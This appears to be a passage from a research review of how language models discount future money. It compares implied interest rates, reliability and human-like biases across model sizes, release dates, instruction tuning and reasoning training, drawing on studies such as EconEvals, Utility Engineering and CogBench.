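|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recent models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large recent models against smaller ones | −33 | +22 (uncertain) | +24 | −16 |

The belief results are what one would expect from more capable systems. One question was which of two hospitals, with about 45 and 15 births a day, records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller one does, because small samples vary more. All four large recent models answered correctly at least 88% of the time. Bini and colleagues also had six models forecast a random series from a chart. In short-term forecasts, the three larger models judged fairly accurately how strongly each value depended on the one before, while the three smaller ones overestimated this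 dependence, as people do.

Larger models clearly gave fewer rational answers than smaller ones. They also gave more human-like answers, but that rise of 22 points has a standard error of 13 points, so it could be due to chance. Some of the rational answers that larger models no longer gave may have been replaced by answers that were neither rational nor human-like. The comparison with older models gives stronger support for a trend toward human-like answers, but newer models differ from older ones in much more than size.

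These estimates also pool all six preference questions, only one of which is about time. The other five concern risk, ambiguity and how a choice is framed, so the size effect is mostly evidence about those topics.

The comparison also depends on which model counts as larger. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count. GPT-4o has the higher MMLU score, 88.7 against 86.5, so the order would be reversed on the accuracy axis in *Utility Engineering*. The Llama pair is the cleanest comparison in Bini and colleagues' study, since the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 have similar designs and training data and differ mainly in size.

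Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the human-like answers to the time question, since models that can judge sampling variation can surely compare $100 with $110. When models labelled their reasoning as analytical rather than intuitive, their answers to the preference questions were about 40 points more likely to be rational, but these self-reports are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers. Asking the models to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility (the standard theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability) made rational answers only about 4 points more likely.

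### More coherent and less consistent

Both studies find that as models become more capable, their time preferences move towards the human pattern, which economists have long treated as the standard example of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues present this shift as part of the emergence of coherent values.

Both descriptions can be right, because hyperbolic discounting follows a single rule but still allows preference reversals. A larger model could therefore become easier to describe and also more likely to abandon a plan in a predictable way. The claim that scale makes models more rational about time does not distinguish between these two changes.

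The studies have conflicting results on gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models become more capable, the value they place on a lottery comes closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Bini and colleagues found that larger models violate the same theory more often. Their different tests may explain the conflict. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether a model's rating of a gamble matches its ratings of the prizes. Bini and colleagues used questions that psychologists chose because people get them wrong. Those questions and the usual answers appear often in the literature that models train on, and larger models may have memorized more of it.

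### Later tests of *Utility Engineering*

Follow-up studies have mostly tested the broad claim about coherent values, not the discounting result. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) took some of the original statements and varied the key consideration in each by degrees, producing 100 "ladders" of increasingly strong versions. If a model's preferences are coherent, a stronger version should win more often against a fixed set of 30 other statements. The models showed this pattern less reliably than the original paper would suggest, and the results suggest that reasoning matters more for coherence than scale does. The discounting experiment already contains a similar ladder, since the later sum rises from $500 to $30,000. But responding sensibly to those increases was nearly a requirement for a model to be included in the published trend, so the trend cannot show how many models did so.

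*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the original fitting procedure on seven newer models, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Accuracy varied little with model size. Qwen3.5-9B, with about 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6%, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4%. If this kind of coherence rose with scale among the models of 2024, it may have largely levelled off by 2026, even for fairly small systems.

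Highly coherent stated preferences may not carry over into behaviour, however. The same researchers then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between the models' stated preferences and what acted as an incentive for them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's deployment setting changed how it ranked countries. A discount curve might be just as sensitive, since changing the persona shifted the Qwen models' questionnaire scores by a factor of 1.6. The curves in *Utility Engineering* come from one-letter answers to questions about hypothetical money, all in a single prompt format.

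## Are newer models more patient and more coherent?

Developers publish release dates even when they keep model sizes secret, so dates are another way to look for a trend. In *EconEvals*, the main study to use them, models released between May 2024 and November 2025 became more coherent in their choices between money now and money later, but not steadily more patient. Experiments from 2023 gave such different results that some of the change since then probably comes from how researchers asked the question.

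### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave two OpenAI models a choice between 1,000 tokens (an invented currency) in one month and a larger number later. The later date was one month to three years after the first, and the return for waiting ranged from 5% to 200% a year. The prompt described the model as a survey participant and asked for only an option number. Models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so Goli and Singh began every conversation with a prewritten reply in which the model agreed to take part.

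GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed with the return. Over a gap of three years, a 5% return makes the later reward 1,157 tokens and a 200% return makes it 27,000, so the return ought to have affected some choices. Goli and Singh call these preferences lexicographic, meaning that the model compares the dates first and considers the amounts only if the dates are the same. GPT-3.5's choices did depend on the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time. But a strictly lexicographic chooser would never wait, and GPT-3.5 waited about one time in five, so it's safer to say that it ignored the return. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did respond to prices when it divided points between two dates, so the task format seems to have mattered a lot.

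GPT-4 chose to wait more often when the return was higher, but only 16% of the time overall. To estimate its discount rate, Goli and Singh assumed exponential discounting with some random error and found the rate that made its choices most likely. With rewards in US dollars, the rate was about 119% a year, so the model valued $100 in a year at about $46 now. Comparable studies of people had found rates between 4% and 30%.

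Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised the share of choices for the later reward to 34.5% and cut its estimated discount rate for token rewards by about a third, from about 200% to about 135%. Part of the model's apparent impatience therefore depended on the prompt.

### How *EconEvals* scores a model

*EconEvals*, a paper from Harvard and Penn State, tested 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and one of the later sums in the table, and explained its choice. The last column gives the continuously compounded annual interest rate that the largest sum would pay.

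| Delay | Later sums | Step | Highest rate on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | 10 cents | 59% |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | 50 cents | 28% |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 | 18% |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 | 18% |

These ranges give 240 questions. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, swapping the order of the two options in half of the runs, for 4,800 answers per model.

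An exponential chooser with rate r is indifferent between $100 now and 100·exp(rT) after T years. It always takes the $100 when the offer is lower and always waits when it is higher. Plotted against the size of the offer, its share of "wait" answers jumps from 0 to 1 at that sum. A real model's share usually climbs more gradually. The researchers compare the model's curve with the sharp jump for each candidate rate from 0% to 20%, in steps of 0.1 points:

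reliability at rate r = 1 − (area between the two curves)/(width of the range of offers)

They average this over the four delays. The rate with the highest average is the model's implied interest rate, and that average is its reliability score.

Suppose that at the one-year delay a model never waits for $104 or less, always waits for $108 or more, and waits increasingly often in between, reaching half the time at $106. The best-fitting jump is at $106, which implies a rate of 5.8%. The area between the curves is 1 and the range is 19 dollars wide, so the reliability is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95. A model that chose at random would score 0.5, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1.

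The competency score is the share of choices a model gets right when the prompt supplies an interest rate to apply. For example, the prompt might specify that the user wants decisions consistent with 7% a year. At that rate, $100 grows to $107.25 in a year, so the model should refuse offers of $106 and $107 and accept $108 and $109. The researchers repeat this for every whole-number rate from 1% to 20% at each delay, using the two offers just below the cutoff and the two just above it.

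### Results for 16 models

| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | Not tested |
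| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Newer models tend to be more reliable, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in reliability among the 16 models (R² = 0.52). The trend also appears within product lines. Successive Claude Sonnet models scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.91, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 0.87, 0.94 and 0.98. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest models, is the main exception.

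Better arithmetic can't explain much of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied a stated interest rate correctly 97% of the time, yet had one of the lowest reliability scores. When the prompt didn't give a rate, the model didn't use a consistent one.

The rates show no such steady trend. Claude 4.5 Opus has a lower rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5.3% against 11.4%), but Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models, so the difference may partly reflect size. Within the Sonnet line, nearly all of the drop came in one step, from 11.4% to 6.9%, and the next model's rate was 6.8%. OpenAI's rate fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.1% for GPT-4.1, then rose to 4.9% for GPT-5. Google's rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The rate also seems to depend on the developer, since the five OpenAI models average 4.7% and the six Claude models 7.2%.

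All but two of the models have discount rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, close to what ordinary savings and investments might pay. A drop from 7% to 4% is an improvement only if the user can't earn more than 4% elsewhere.

GPT-4's 119% in 2023 is far outside this range. A chooser with that rate would need about $106.70 in a month to give up $100 now. The largest one-month offer in *EconEvals* is $105, so such a chooser would have taken the $100 on all 240 questions and scored the maximum 20%. Some of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may be real, but GPT-4 played a survey participant who gave no reasons, while GPT-4o explained a choice made for someone else. Running the 2023 prompts on current models would show how much of the drop comes from the models.

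The questionnaire results are also hard to reconcile with these rates. A model with Claude 4.5 Opus's discount rate of 5.3% should choose to wait on all or nearly all 27 items of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, but the unspecified Claude model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested chose to wait on about two-thirds of them.

### Do the rates fall with delay?

A hyperbolic chooser has no single interest rate. With a discount rate of k per year, its implied rate over T years is ln(1 + kT)/T, which falls as T grows, slightly over the first year and more between one year and five. *EconEvals* also reports the best-fitting rate for each delay separately, so its results can be checked against this prediction. The last two rows of the table show what two simple rules would produce.

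| | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.1275 per year | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
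| Constant 5.5% plus a flat 60 cents | 12.6% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the only one of the 16 models whose discount rate falls at every step. For 12 of the others, the rate rises between one year and five, where a hyperbola predicts the largest drop. The predicted drop is small for a patient chooser, about half a percentage point at a rate near 6%, so noise could hide it in some models but is less likely to hide it in 12.

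More often, the rate is high at one month and roughly flat afterwards. Nine models have their highest rate at one month. The researchers suggest that these models may be allowing for the trouble of waiting, which is about the same for a month as for a year. Discounting at a constant 5.5% and adding 60 cents for the inconvenience gives rates close to GPT-4o's at all four delays. The 60 cents affects the one-month rate most because it is large compared with one month's interest on $100 but very small compared with five years' interest.

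Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave this reason in one of its 20 answers to the question about $105 in a month, the only answer in which it took the $100. It said that for most users an extra $5 would not be worth keeping track of the money for a month, and it also mentioned the risk of non-payment and the value of having cash in hand. From six months onwards, the model's rates are close to the hyperbola in the table, but its 24.8% at one month is about twice what that hyperbola predicts. That figure is also above the 20% at which the researchers say their search stopped, so they presumably searched a wider range for the separate delays.

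These results conflict with *Utility Engineering*, where GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one badly. In *EconEvals*, its discount rate is nearly constant beyond six months. The earlier study used larger sums and accepted only a one-letter answer, so GPT-4o may have treated the question differently in the two studies.

The earlier reward in *EconEvals* is always available immediately, so the test can't detect a preference reversal directly. Bini and colleagues tested older models for reversals. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of their six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four, including a preference for $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later the same year, would need only about $101 in a month to give up $100 now, judging by its one-month rate in *EconEvals*. Two models from one company are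 unlikely to differ that much in patience, which suggests that Claude 3 Opus was repeating the textbook answer.

### What the reliability score measures

The score compares every delay with a single constant discount rate. A model can therefore score lower if it answers inconsistently at one delay, or if it answers consistently at each delay but uses different rates across them. A perfect hyperbolic chooser would score below 1 even though one rule explains all of its choices.

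For 15 of the 16 models, overall reliability differs by less than 0.03 from the average of the model's four separate scores. These models therefore lose points mainly by answering inconsistently at a given delay, and newer models are more reliable mostly because their answers are less noisy. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose separate scores average about 0.91 while its overall score is 0.84. Its reliability is low partly because it discounts near and distant rewards at different rates, so its choices are more orderly than the overall score suggests.

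The score also depends on the range of offers. If a model wavers between a rate of 5% and a rate of 10%, the offers between those two cutoffs cover 9% of the range at one month but 28% at one year. The same indecision therefore lowers the score about three times as much at the longer delay, which may partly explain why GPT-4o's reliability falls from 0.94 at one month to 0.87 at one year.

A robustness test added a user's name to the prompt, using 36 names and six models at the one-year delay. The names had no significant overall effect on implied rates, and differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, however, used a slightly higher rate for typically female names than for typically male ones, 13.0% against 12.3%. The overall result suggests that the rates are robust to small changes in the prompt, but a name is a very small change, and changing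 the persona moved the Qwen models' questionnaire scores far more.

A model that chooses reliably about time may be less reliable in other choices. In another *EconEvals* test, models assigned workers to tasks and had to balance a company's revenue against equal pay. GPT-5, which had the highest reliability on the patience test, scored only 0.77 on this one, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.99. Coherence about time also varies between models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the small Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B often responded less sensibly to delay and return than the Llama models.

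### Larger and smaller models of the same generation

*EconEvals* includes three groups of models, each from a single company and generation. Comparing models within a group removes some of the differences between old and new models, but this relies on the assumption that the more expensive versions are larger.

| Generation | Smaller | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 5.5%, reliability 0.82 | Sonnet: 6.8%, 0.91 | Opus: 5.3%, 0.95 |
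| Gemini 2.5 | Flash: 4.9%, 0.90 | – | Pro: 5.4%, 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini: 3.8%, 0.95 | – | GPT-5: 4.9%, 0.98 |

In all three groups, the largest model is the most reliable, but it is the most patient only in the Claude group, where it leads the smallest by just 0.2 points. Size can also matter more than release date. Haiku 4.5 came out about five months after Claude 4 Sonnet but is less reliable (0.82 against 0.87). Three groups are too few to establish a rule, and the gap of 0.03 between the two GPT-5 models is small, but the results fit the idea that size improves coherence and has no consistent effect on patience.

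### What a release date stands for

A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. It may be larger, and its training text is more recent and often better chosen. The developer will also have revised the examples and human ratings used to train it as an assistant, and many models released since late 2024 have had reasoning training too. Any of these changes could affect how a model chooses between earlier and later rewards, so a trend across release dates reflects their combined effect.

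A model's patience may be particularly easy to change in training without changing its ability. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model (trained it further on chosen examples) to have particular attitudes to financial risk, and its choices then closely matched those targets. If the same is possible for time preferences, developers could unintentionally raise or lower a model's discount rate through their choice of training examples.

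*EconEvals* also used each company's default reasoning settings, which differed. OpenAI's reasoning models ran at medium effort and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at high effort, while the newer Claude models ran with extended thinking off. Comparing Claude 4.5 Opus with GPT-5 therefore sets a model that wrote only a visible explanation against one that first worked through the problem at length. The Sonnet models' reliability still rose from 0.80 to 0.91 without extended thinking, so extended thinking can't be the only cause of the trend.

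OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two days apart in April 2025, so comparing them nearly holds the date constant. Only o4-mini had reasoning training, but their implied rates are 4.1% and 3.9%, and both have a reliability of 0.94. This suggests that reasoning training is not essential for coherent choices about money, although o4-mini is probably also smaller, which could hide an effect of the training.

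### Evidence from choices between gambles

As with patience, newer models choose more consistently between gambles, but this doesn't show that their preferences have improved. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with people on gambling tasks. Random variation in the models' choices fell with each version, and the newer models were more consistent than the human participants. The models also took more risks over these versions, until GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did.

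Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and avoided options that were worse in every respect. But changing an option's position in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This affects the choice only when the model is close to indifferent, but *EconEvals* estimates its interest rates from the point of indifference. Swapping the order of the options in half of the runs should keep a preference for the first or second position from shifting the estimated rate much, but such a preference would still lower the reliability score.

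The newest models in *EconEvals* date from November 2025. The nearest evidence for 2026 models comes from *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 28 pairs of gambles in 25,920 calls. The models often chose a safer gamble with a modest prize over a riskier one with a large prize, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to value each separately. This inconsistency, which psychologists first documented in people in the 1970s, persisted even at the models' highest reasoning settings. *EconEvals* asks models to choose between options but not to price them, so it would miss the equivalent for time, in which a model takes $100 now over $106 in a year but values the $106 at more than $100 today.

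## What do instruction tuning and human feedback do to time preferences?

Nearly all the models discussed so far are assistants, so their answers reflect both the text they learned from and the training developers added later. Separating the two effects would require asking a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions about money now and money later. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison. The best direct evidence is one pair of models in a 2024 benchmark, where the assistant appeared far more patient than its base model, but the test has serious flaws. Studies of risk suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's choices more regular without changing its default attitude to risk much, and that developers can train a model to have a different attitude.

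### How to question a base model

Because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it, researchers end the prompt just before the answer, for example with the words "I prefer option". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and if its developer has released the model for download, researchers can read those probabilities directly. If "1" means taking the money now and "2" means waiting, then

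share for waiting = P(2) / (P(1) + P(2))

A model that gives 30% to "1", 15% to "2" and 55% to everything else has a share of 0.15/0.45, or one third.

That share means little when most of the probability goes to other tokens. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used this method on 120 pairs of base models and assistants, and dropped a pair from a test if either model gave the permitted answers less than 80% of the probability on average. The permitted answers received about 90% of the probability when the prompt ended with the opening of a structured data record with the decision left blank, but less than 10% when the ending was unstructured. Some assistants have a milder version of the problem. Buchanan and Foster found that the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other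 than the answer letters, although most models gave them almost none.

The format of the prompt can also bias a comparison between base models and assistants. An assistant's prompt normally includes markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and a base model has not learned to use them. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested how well both kinds of model predicted people's moves in games, with and without the markers. When both kinds used the same format, the base models won about five times as many comparisons as the assistants, whether or not the markers were present. A study of discounting would need the same check.

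### What a base model's answer stands for

Even accurately measured probabilities aren't comparable between the two models, because a base model's probability is a forecast of what an unknown writer would say next. Suppose half the people in its training text discount at 5% a year, half discount at 15%, and all of them choose consistently. Given a choice between $100 now and a larger sum in a year, the patient half will wait for anything above $105.13 and the impatient half for anything above $116.18. An ideal base model that knows nothing about the respondent should assign a 50% probability to waiting for any offer between those amounts.

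On the reliability scale in *EconEvals*, this base model would score about 0.71 at the one-year delay, while the least reliable of the 16 assistants tested had an overall score of 0.75. The base model would look indecisive even though it was accurately predicting people who were all decisive. An assistant answers as one consistent character, a helpful adviser, so its probabilities are closer to describing its own choices.

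Human feedback should also turn split answers into firm ones. Shapira and colleagues cite a theoretical result for the standard form of this training, in which the best possible outcome is

P(assistant gives x) ∝ P(base model gives x) · exp(s(x)/c)

Here s(x) is the score for answer x from a reward model trained to predict human ratings, and c sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose raters mildly favour advice to wait, so that "wait" scores one point more than "take the money", and c is 0.25. The odds of waiting then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The assistant would wait 98% of the time wherever the base model was split 50–50. Its answers would switch cleanly at about $105, with a reliability of about 0.99 and an implied rate of about 5%.

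If raters had mildly favoured taking the money, the reliability would be the same but the implied rate would be about 15%. Either kind of feedback would make the model look more coherent, but whether it became more patient would depend only on which option the raters favoured.

### The Llama 2 pair in *CogBench*

The one direct comparison is in *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which ran seven psychology experiments on 35 language models. Its discounting experiment adapts a survey that Ruggeri and colleagues gave to people in 61 countries. The model chooses between $500 now and a larger sum in a year, then between $5,000 now and a larger sum in a year, and then between paying $500 now and paying more in a year. Four further questions test for known inconsistencies. A model that always picks the later option scores 0, and one that always picks the sooner option scores 19.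 The prompts end with "I prefer option" so that base models can complete them.

The table summarises the paper's written discussion of the results for its best-known models. The sizes of the commercial models are the researchers' best guesses.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Feedback training | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70 | 70 | None | Short-sighted |
| LLaMA-2-70-chat | 70 | Human ratings | Far-sighted |
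| text-bison (Google) | 340 | Human ratings | Short-sighted |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 170 | Human ratings | Far-sighted |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 100–200 | AI ratings | Far-sighted |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1,760 | Human ratings | Close to people |

The two Llama models are the same size and were pretrained on the same 2 trillion tokens of text, but only the chat version was also tuned on conversations and human ratings. That tuning probably explains the difference between them, if the test measured discounting properly. The other rows show that feedback training doesn't reliably produce patience, since text-bison had it and was still short-sighted. Patience doesn't vary consistently with model size either.

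Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran regressions on the features of all 35 models, but none of them used discounting as the outcome. Larger models performed better overall and made more use of the structure of a two-stage planning game. Models trained on human feedback were better at judging whether their own choices were right. On average across all ten behavioural measures, they were also 11.7% closer to people than models without human feedback. This average can't show whether discounting moved towards or away from the human pattern.

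The discounting test can't distinguish a model that was 51% sure from one that was certain, because each model answered once, with a setting that always picks the most probable answer. In the examples from the two main sets of questions about gains, for $500 and $5,000, the immediate sum is also always option 1, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look short-sighted. Buchanan and Foster found that six of the seven open models they tested leaned towards the first of two identical options.

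The follow-up questions also seem to change the offers in the wrong direction. In one example, the model takes $5,000 now over $5,500 in a year, and the next offers for waiting are $5,100 and $5,050, which it has even more reason to refuse. In another, it agrees to wait for $550, and the next offer is $600. If the experiment followed these examples, a sensible chooser would never change its answer within a set of questions about gains, so it could score only 0 or 5 on each set.

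The questions about payments are also a problem. A patient person would rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year, but the scoring, as the paper describes it, counts every choice of the sooner option as impatience. Someone who waited for every gain and paid every bill early would score at least 5 out of 19 for impatience, while someone who always chose the later option would score 0. The base Llama model may well have been less patient than the chat model, but its score could also reflect a preference for the option listed first.

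### Do assistants answer more like people?

*CogBench* found that feedback training brings models closer to people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, found the opposite. The team collected transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model gave to each person's responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their tuned versions did in almost every direct comparison. For instruction tuning, the average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations.

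However, the gap has grown in newer models. In Alibaba's models, it was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. *CogBench* compares a model's own choices with those of the average person, and a base model that answers erratically does badly on that test. Binz and colleagues give a higher score to a model that spreads its probability over the answers different people give, which a model with one firm answer can't do. This is only part of the explanation, because tuning did more than make the models more certain. A further analysis showed that their most probable answer matched people's answers less often than before tuning.

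Binz and colleagues report their main results by broad domain, not separately for discounting. The Qwen3 assistants that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were much more patient than people on the Kirby questionnaire. This is consistent with tuning moving models away from typical human answers, but the questionnaire results include no base models, which might be just as patient.

Choices between money now and money later may also be an exception to the general pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted people better than assistants did in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds. But assistants predicted people better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on simple choices between two lotteries. The researchers suggest that tuning pushes models towards textbook answers, which predict people fairly well in simple, familiar problems.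 Choosing between $100 now and $110 in a year is also a simple, familiar problem.

One of their games did involve delay. Two players bargained over a sum that lost value with each round they failed to agree, which the researchers described to participants as inflation. At a factor of 0.8, for example, $100 in one round is worth $80 in the next. Base models predicted people's decisions better at every setting of the game, although their lead shrank to 10 wins against 7 when the first player's factor was 0.8. Because the rules state how much players lose by waiting, the game tests how well models predict reactions to a known loss and provides little evidence about patience.

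### The nearest matched comparison: attitudes to risk

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions on choices about risk. They first gave the models a 13-question survey from financial planning, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks, using prompts that were neutral, encouraged risk or encouraged caution. They then had the models choose between pairs of gambles, fitted a wide range of utility formulas to the choices, and checked how many new choices the best formula predicted. Guessing would get about half of them right.

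| Model | Type | Neutral prompt | Risk-taking prompt | Cautious prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Assistant | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Assistant | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
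| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |

Instruction tuning made both families slightly more cautious by default, by about 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen, and all six models stayed in the survey's "average" band. It had a larger effect on how far a prompt could move the models, widening the gap between the risk-taking and cautious prompts from 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Choices between gambles also became easier to describe with a single formula, and the type of formula that fitted best stayed the same in both families.

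If time preferences behave the same way, an assistant should be about as patient as its base model under a neutral prompt, but more coherent and easier to shift with a persona. That would fit the *EconEvals* results, where newer models became more reliable but not steadily more patient, and the Qwen assistants' questionnaire scores, which moved with the persona.

The analogy between risk and time has limits. The study covers two pairs of small models, and some of the gain in coherence may come from the assistant answering as one person, because a base model forecasts a mixed group of people, which no single formula fits well. Once a user's interest rate is known, a choice between $100 now and $110 in a year also has a financially correct answer, which most choices between gambles lack. Training on good financial advice could therefore change a model's discount rate more than its attitude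 to risk. Tuning also evidently changes the default attitude to risk in some cases. In *CogBench*, one of the two Llama 2 models took no risks in a game about inflating a balloon without bursting it, and the other always risked everything.

The study can't isolate what human ratings add to instruction tuning either. Wang and colleagues call their third group "RLHF-aligned", meaning trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but one of its two models specialises in mathematics and the other was trained on the written working of a reasoning model.

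*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) sets out a way to test whether a model's cognitive biases come from its instruction data or its base model. If they come from instruction tuning, different base models tuned on the same data should develop similar biases. If they come from pretraining, a base model should keep its biases whatever instruction data it is tuned on. Applying the same design to discount rates would show whether an assistant's patience comes from instruction tuning or pretraining.

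### Training in a chosen attitude

Buchanan and Foster went further and tried to give a model an attitude of their choosing. They describe a chooser's attitude to risk with the formula

V = μ − βR

where μ is an investment's expected return in percent and R is the square of that return plus the square of its standard deviation. A higher β means more caution. For each pair of investments in the training set, they worked out the odds with which a chooser with the target β would pick each one, then adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct until its own odds matched. They tested the result on pairs that the model had not seen.

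As an example, the last column of the table shows the chance, calculated from their fitted values, of choosing an investment with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation over one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fitted β | Strength of response | Chance of choosing the riskier investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.009 | 0.039 | 47% |
| Trained towards β = 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.72 | 67% |
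| Trained towards β = 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.00 | 99% |

Both fitted values are very close to their targets. Buchanan and Foster say the targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are about 3.5 and 4.3 of their reported standard errors away from the targets. These differences are too small to matter in practice. A more important limitation is that both targets were less cautious than the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can make a model more cautious.

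Training also made the model act more strongly on its preferences. The "strength of response", which is how far the odds move when one investment becomes more valuable than another, rose by a factor of about 18 for one target and 26 for the other. The original model's caution was so weak that it chose between the two example investments almost at random. Results on the coherence checks were mixed. Both trained models put more probability on the answer letters and were less swayed by the order of identical options. But the one trained towards 0.0045 ranked investments slightly less consistently than the original and was more sensitive to adding a clearly worse third option.

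The equivalent for time preferences would be to replace V with the exponential formula A·exp(−rt) and train towards a chosen r. There is no obvious reason this would fail, since the model would again be learning to match odds on two-option questions about money. But success would show only that deliberate training can change a model's discount rate. Ordinary instruction tuning contains few such questions, and its effect on the discount rate could be small or could vary between developers.

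It is also unclear how far an attitude learned in training carries over to other tasks. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues asked open models to divide a sum of money with another player. Most offered a nearly even split, but kept more for themselves when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange. Cook and colleagues warn that feedback training can hide a model's preferences by rewarding the answers people approve of. They also gave the models a job-search task, where the offers a model accepts or rejects imply a discount factor without any direct question about money now or later. The choices in this task were harder to explain with consistent preferences, and the preferences were more fragile.

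Buchanan and Foster's measurements come from a single token that the model produces without reasoning first, so they don't show whether an attitude trained in this way would persist if the model reasoned at length before answering.

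## Does reasoning training make choices more patient or more consistent?

Models usually make more consistent choices when they work through a question in writing before answering, but there is little evidence that this makes them more patient. Most of these gains appeared in tests of gambles or general preferences, and the most direct test of choices about time found much less improvement. Studies also use "reasoning" to mean several different things, only one of which is the training that developers give a reasoning model.

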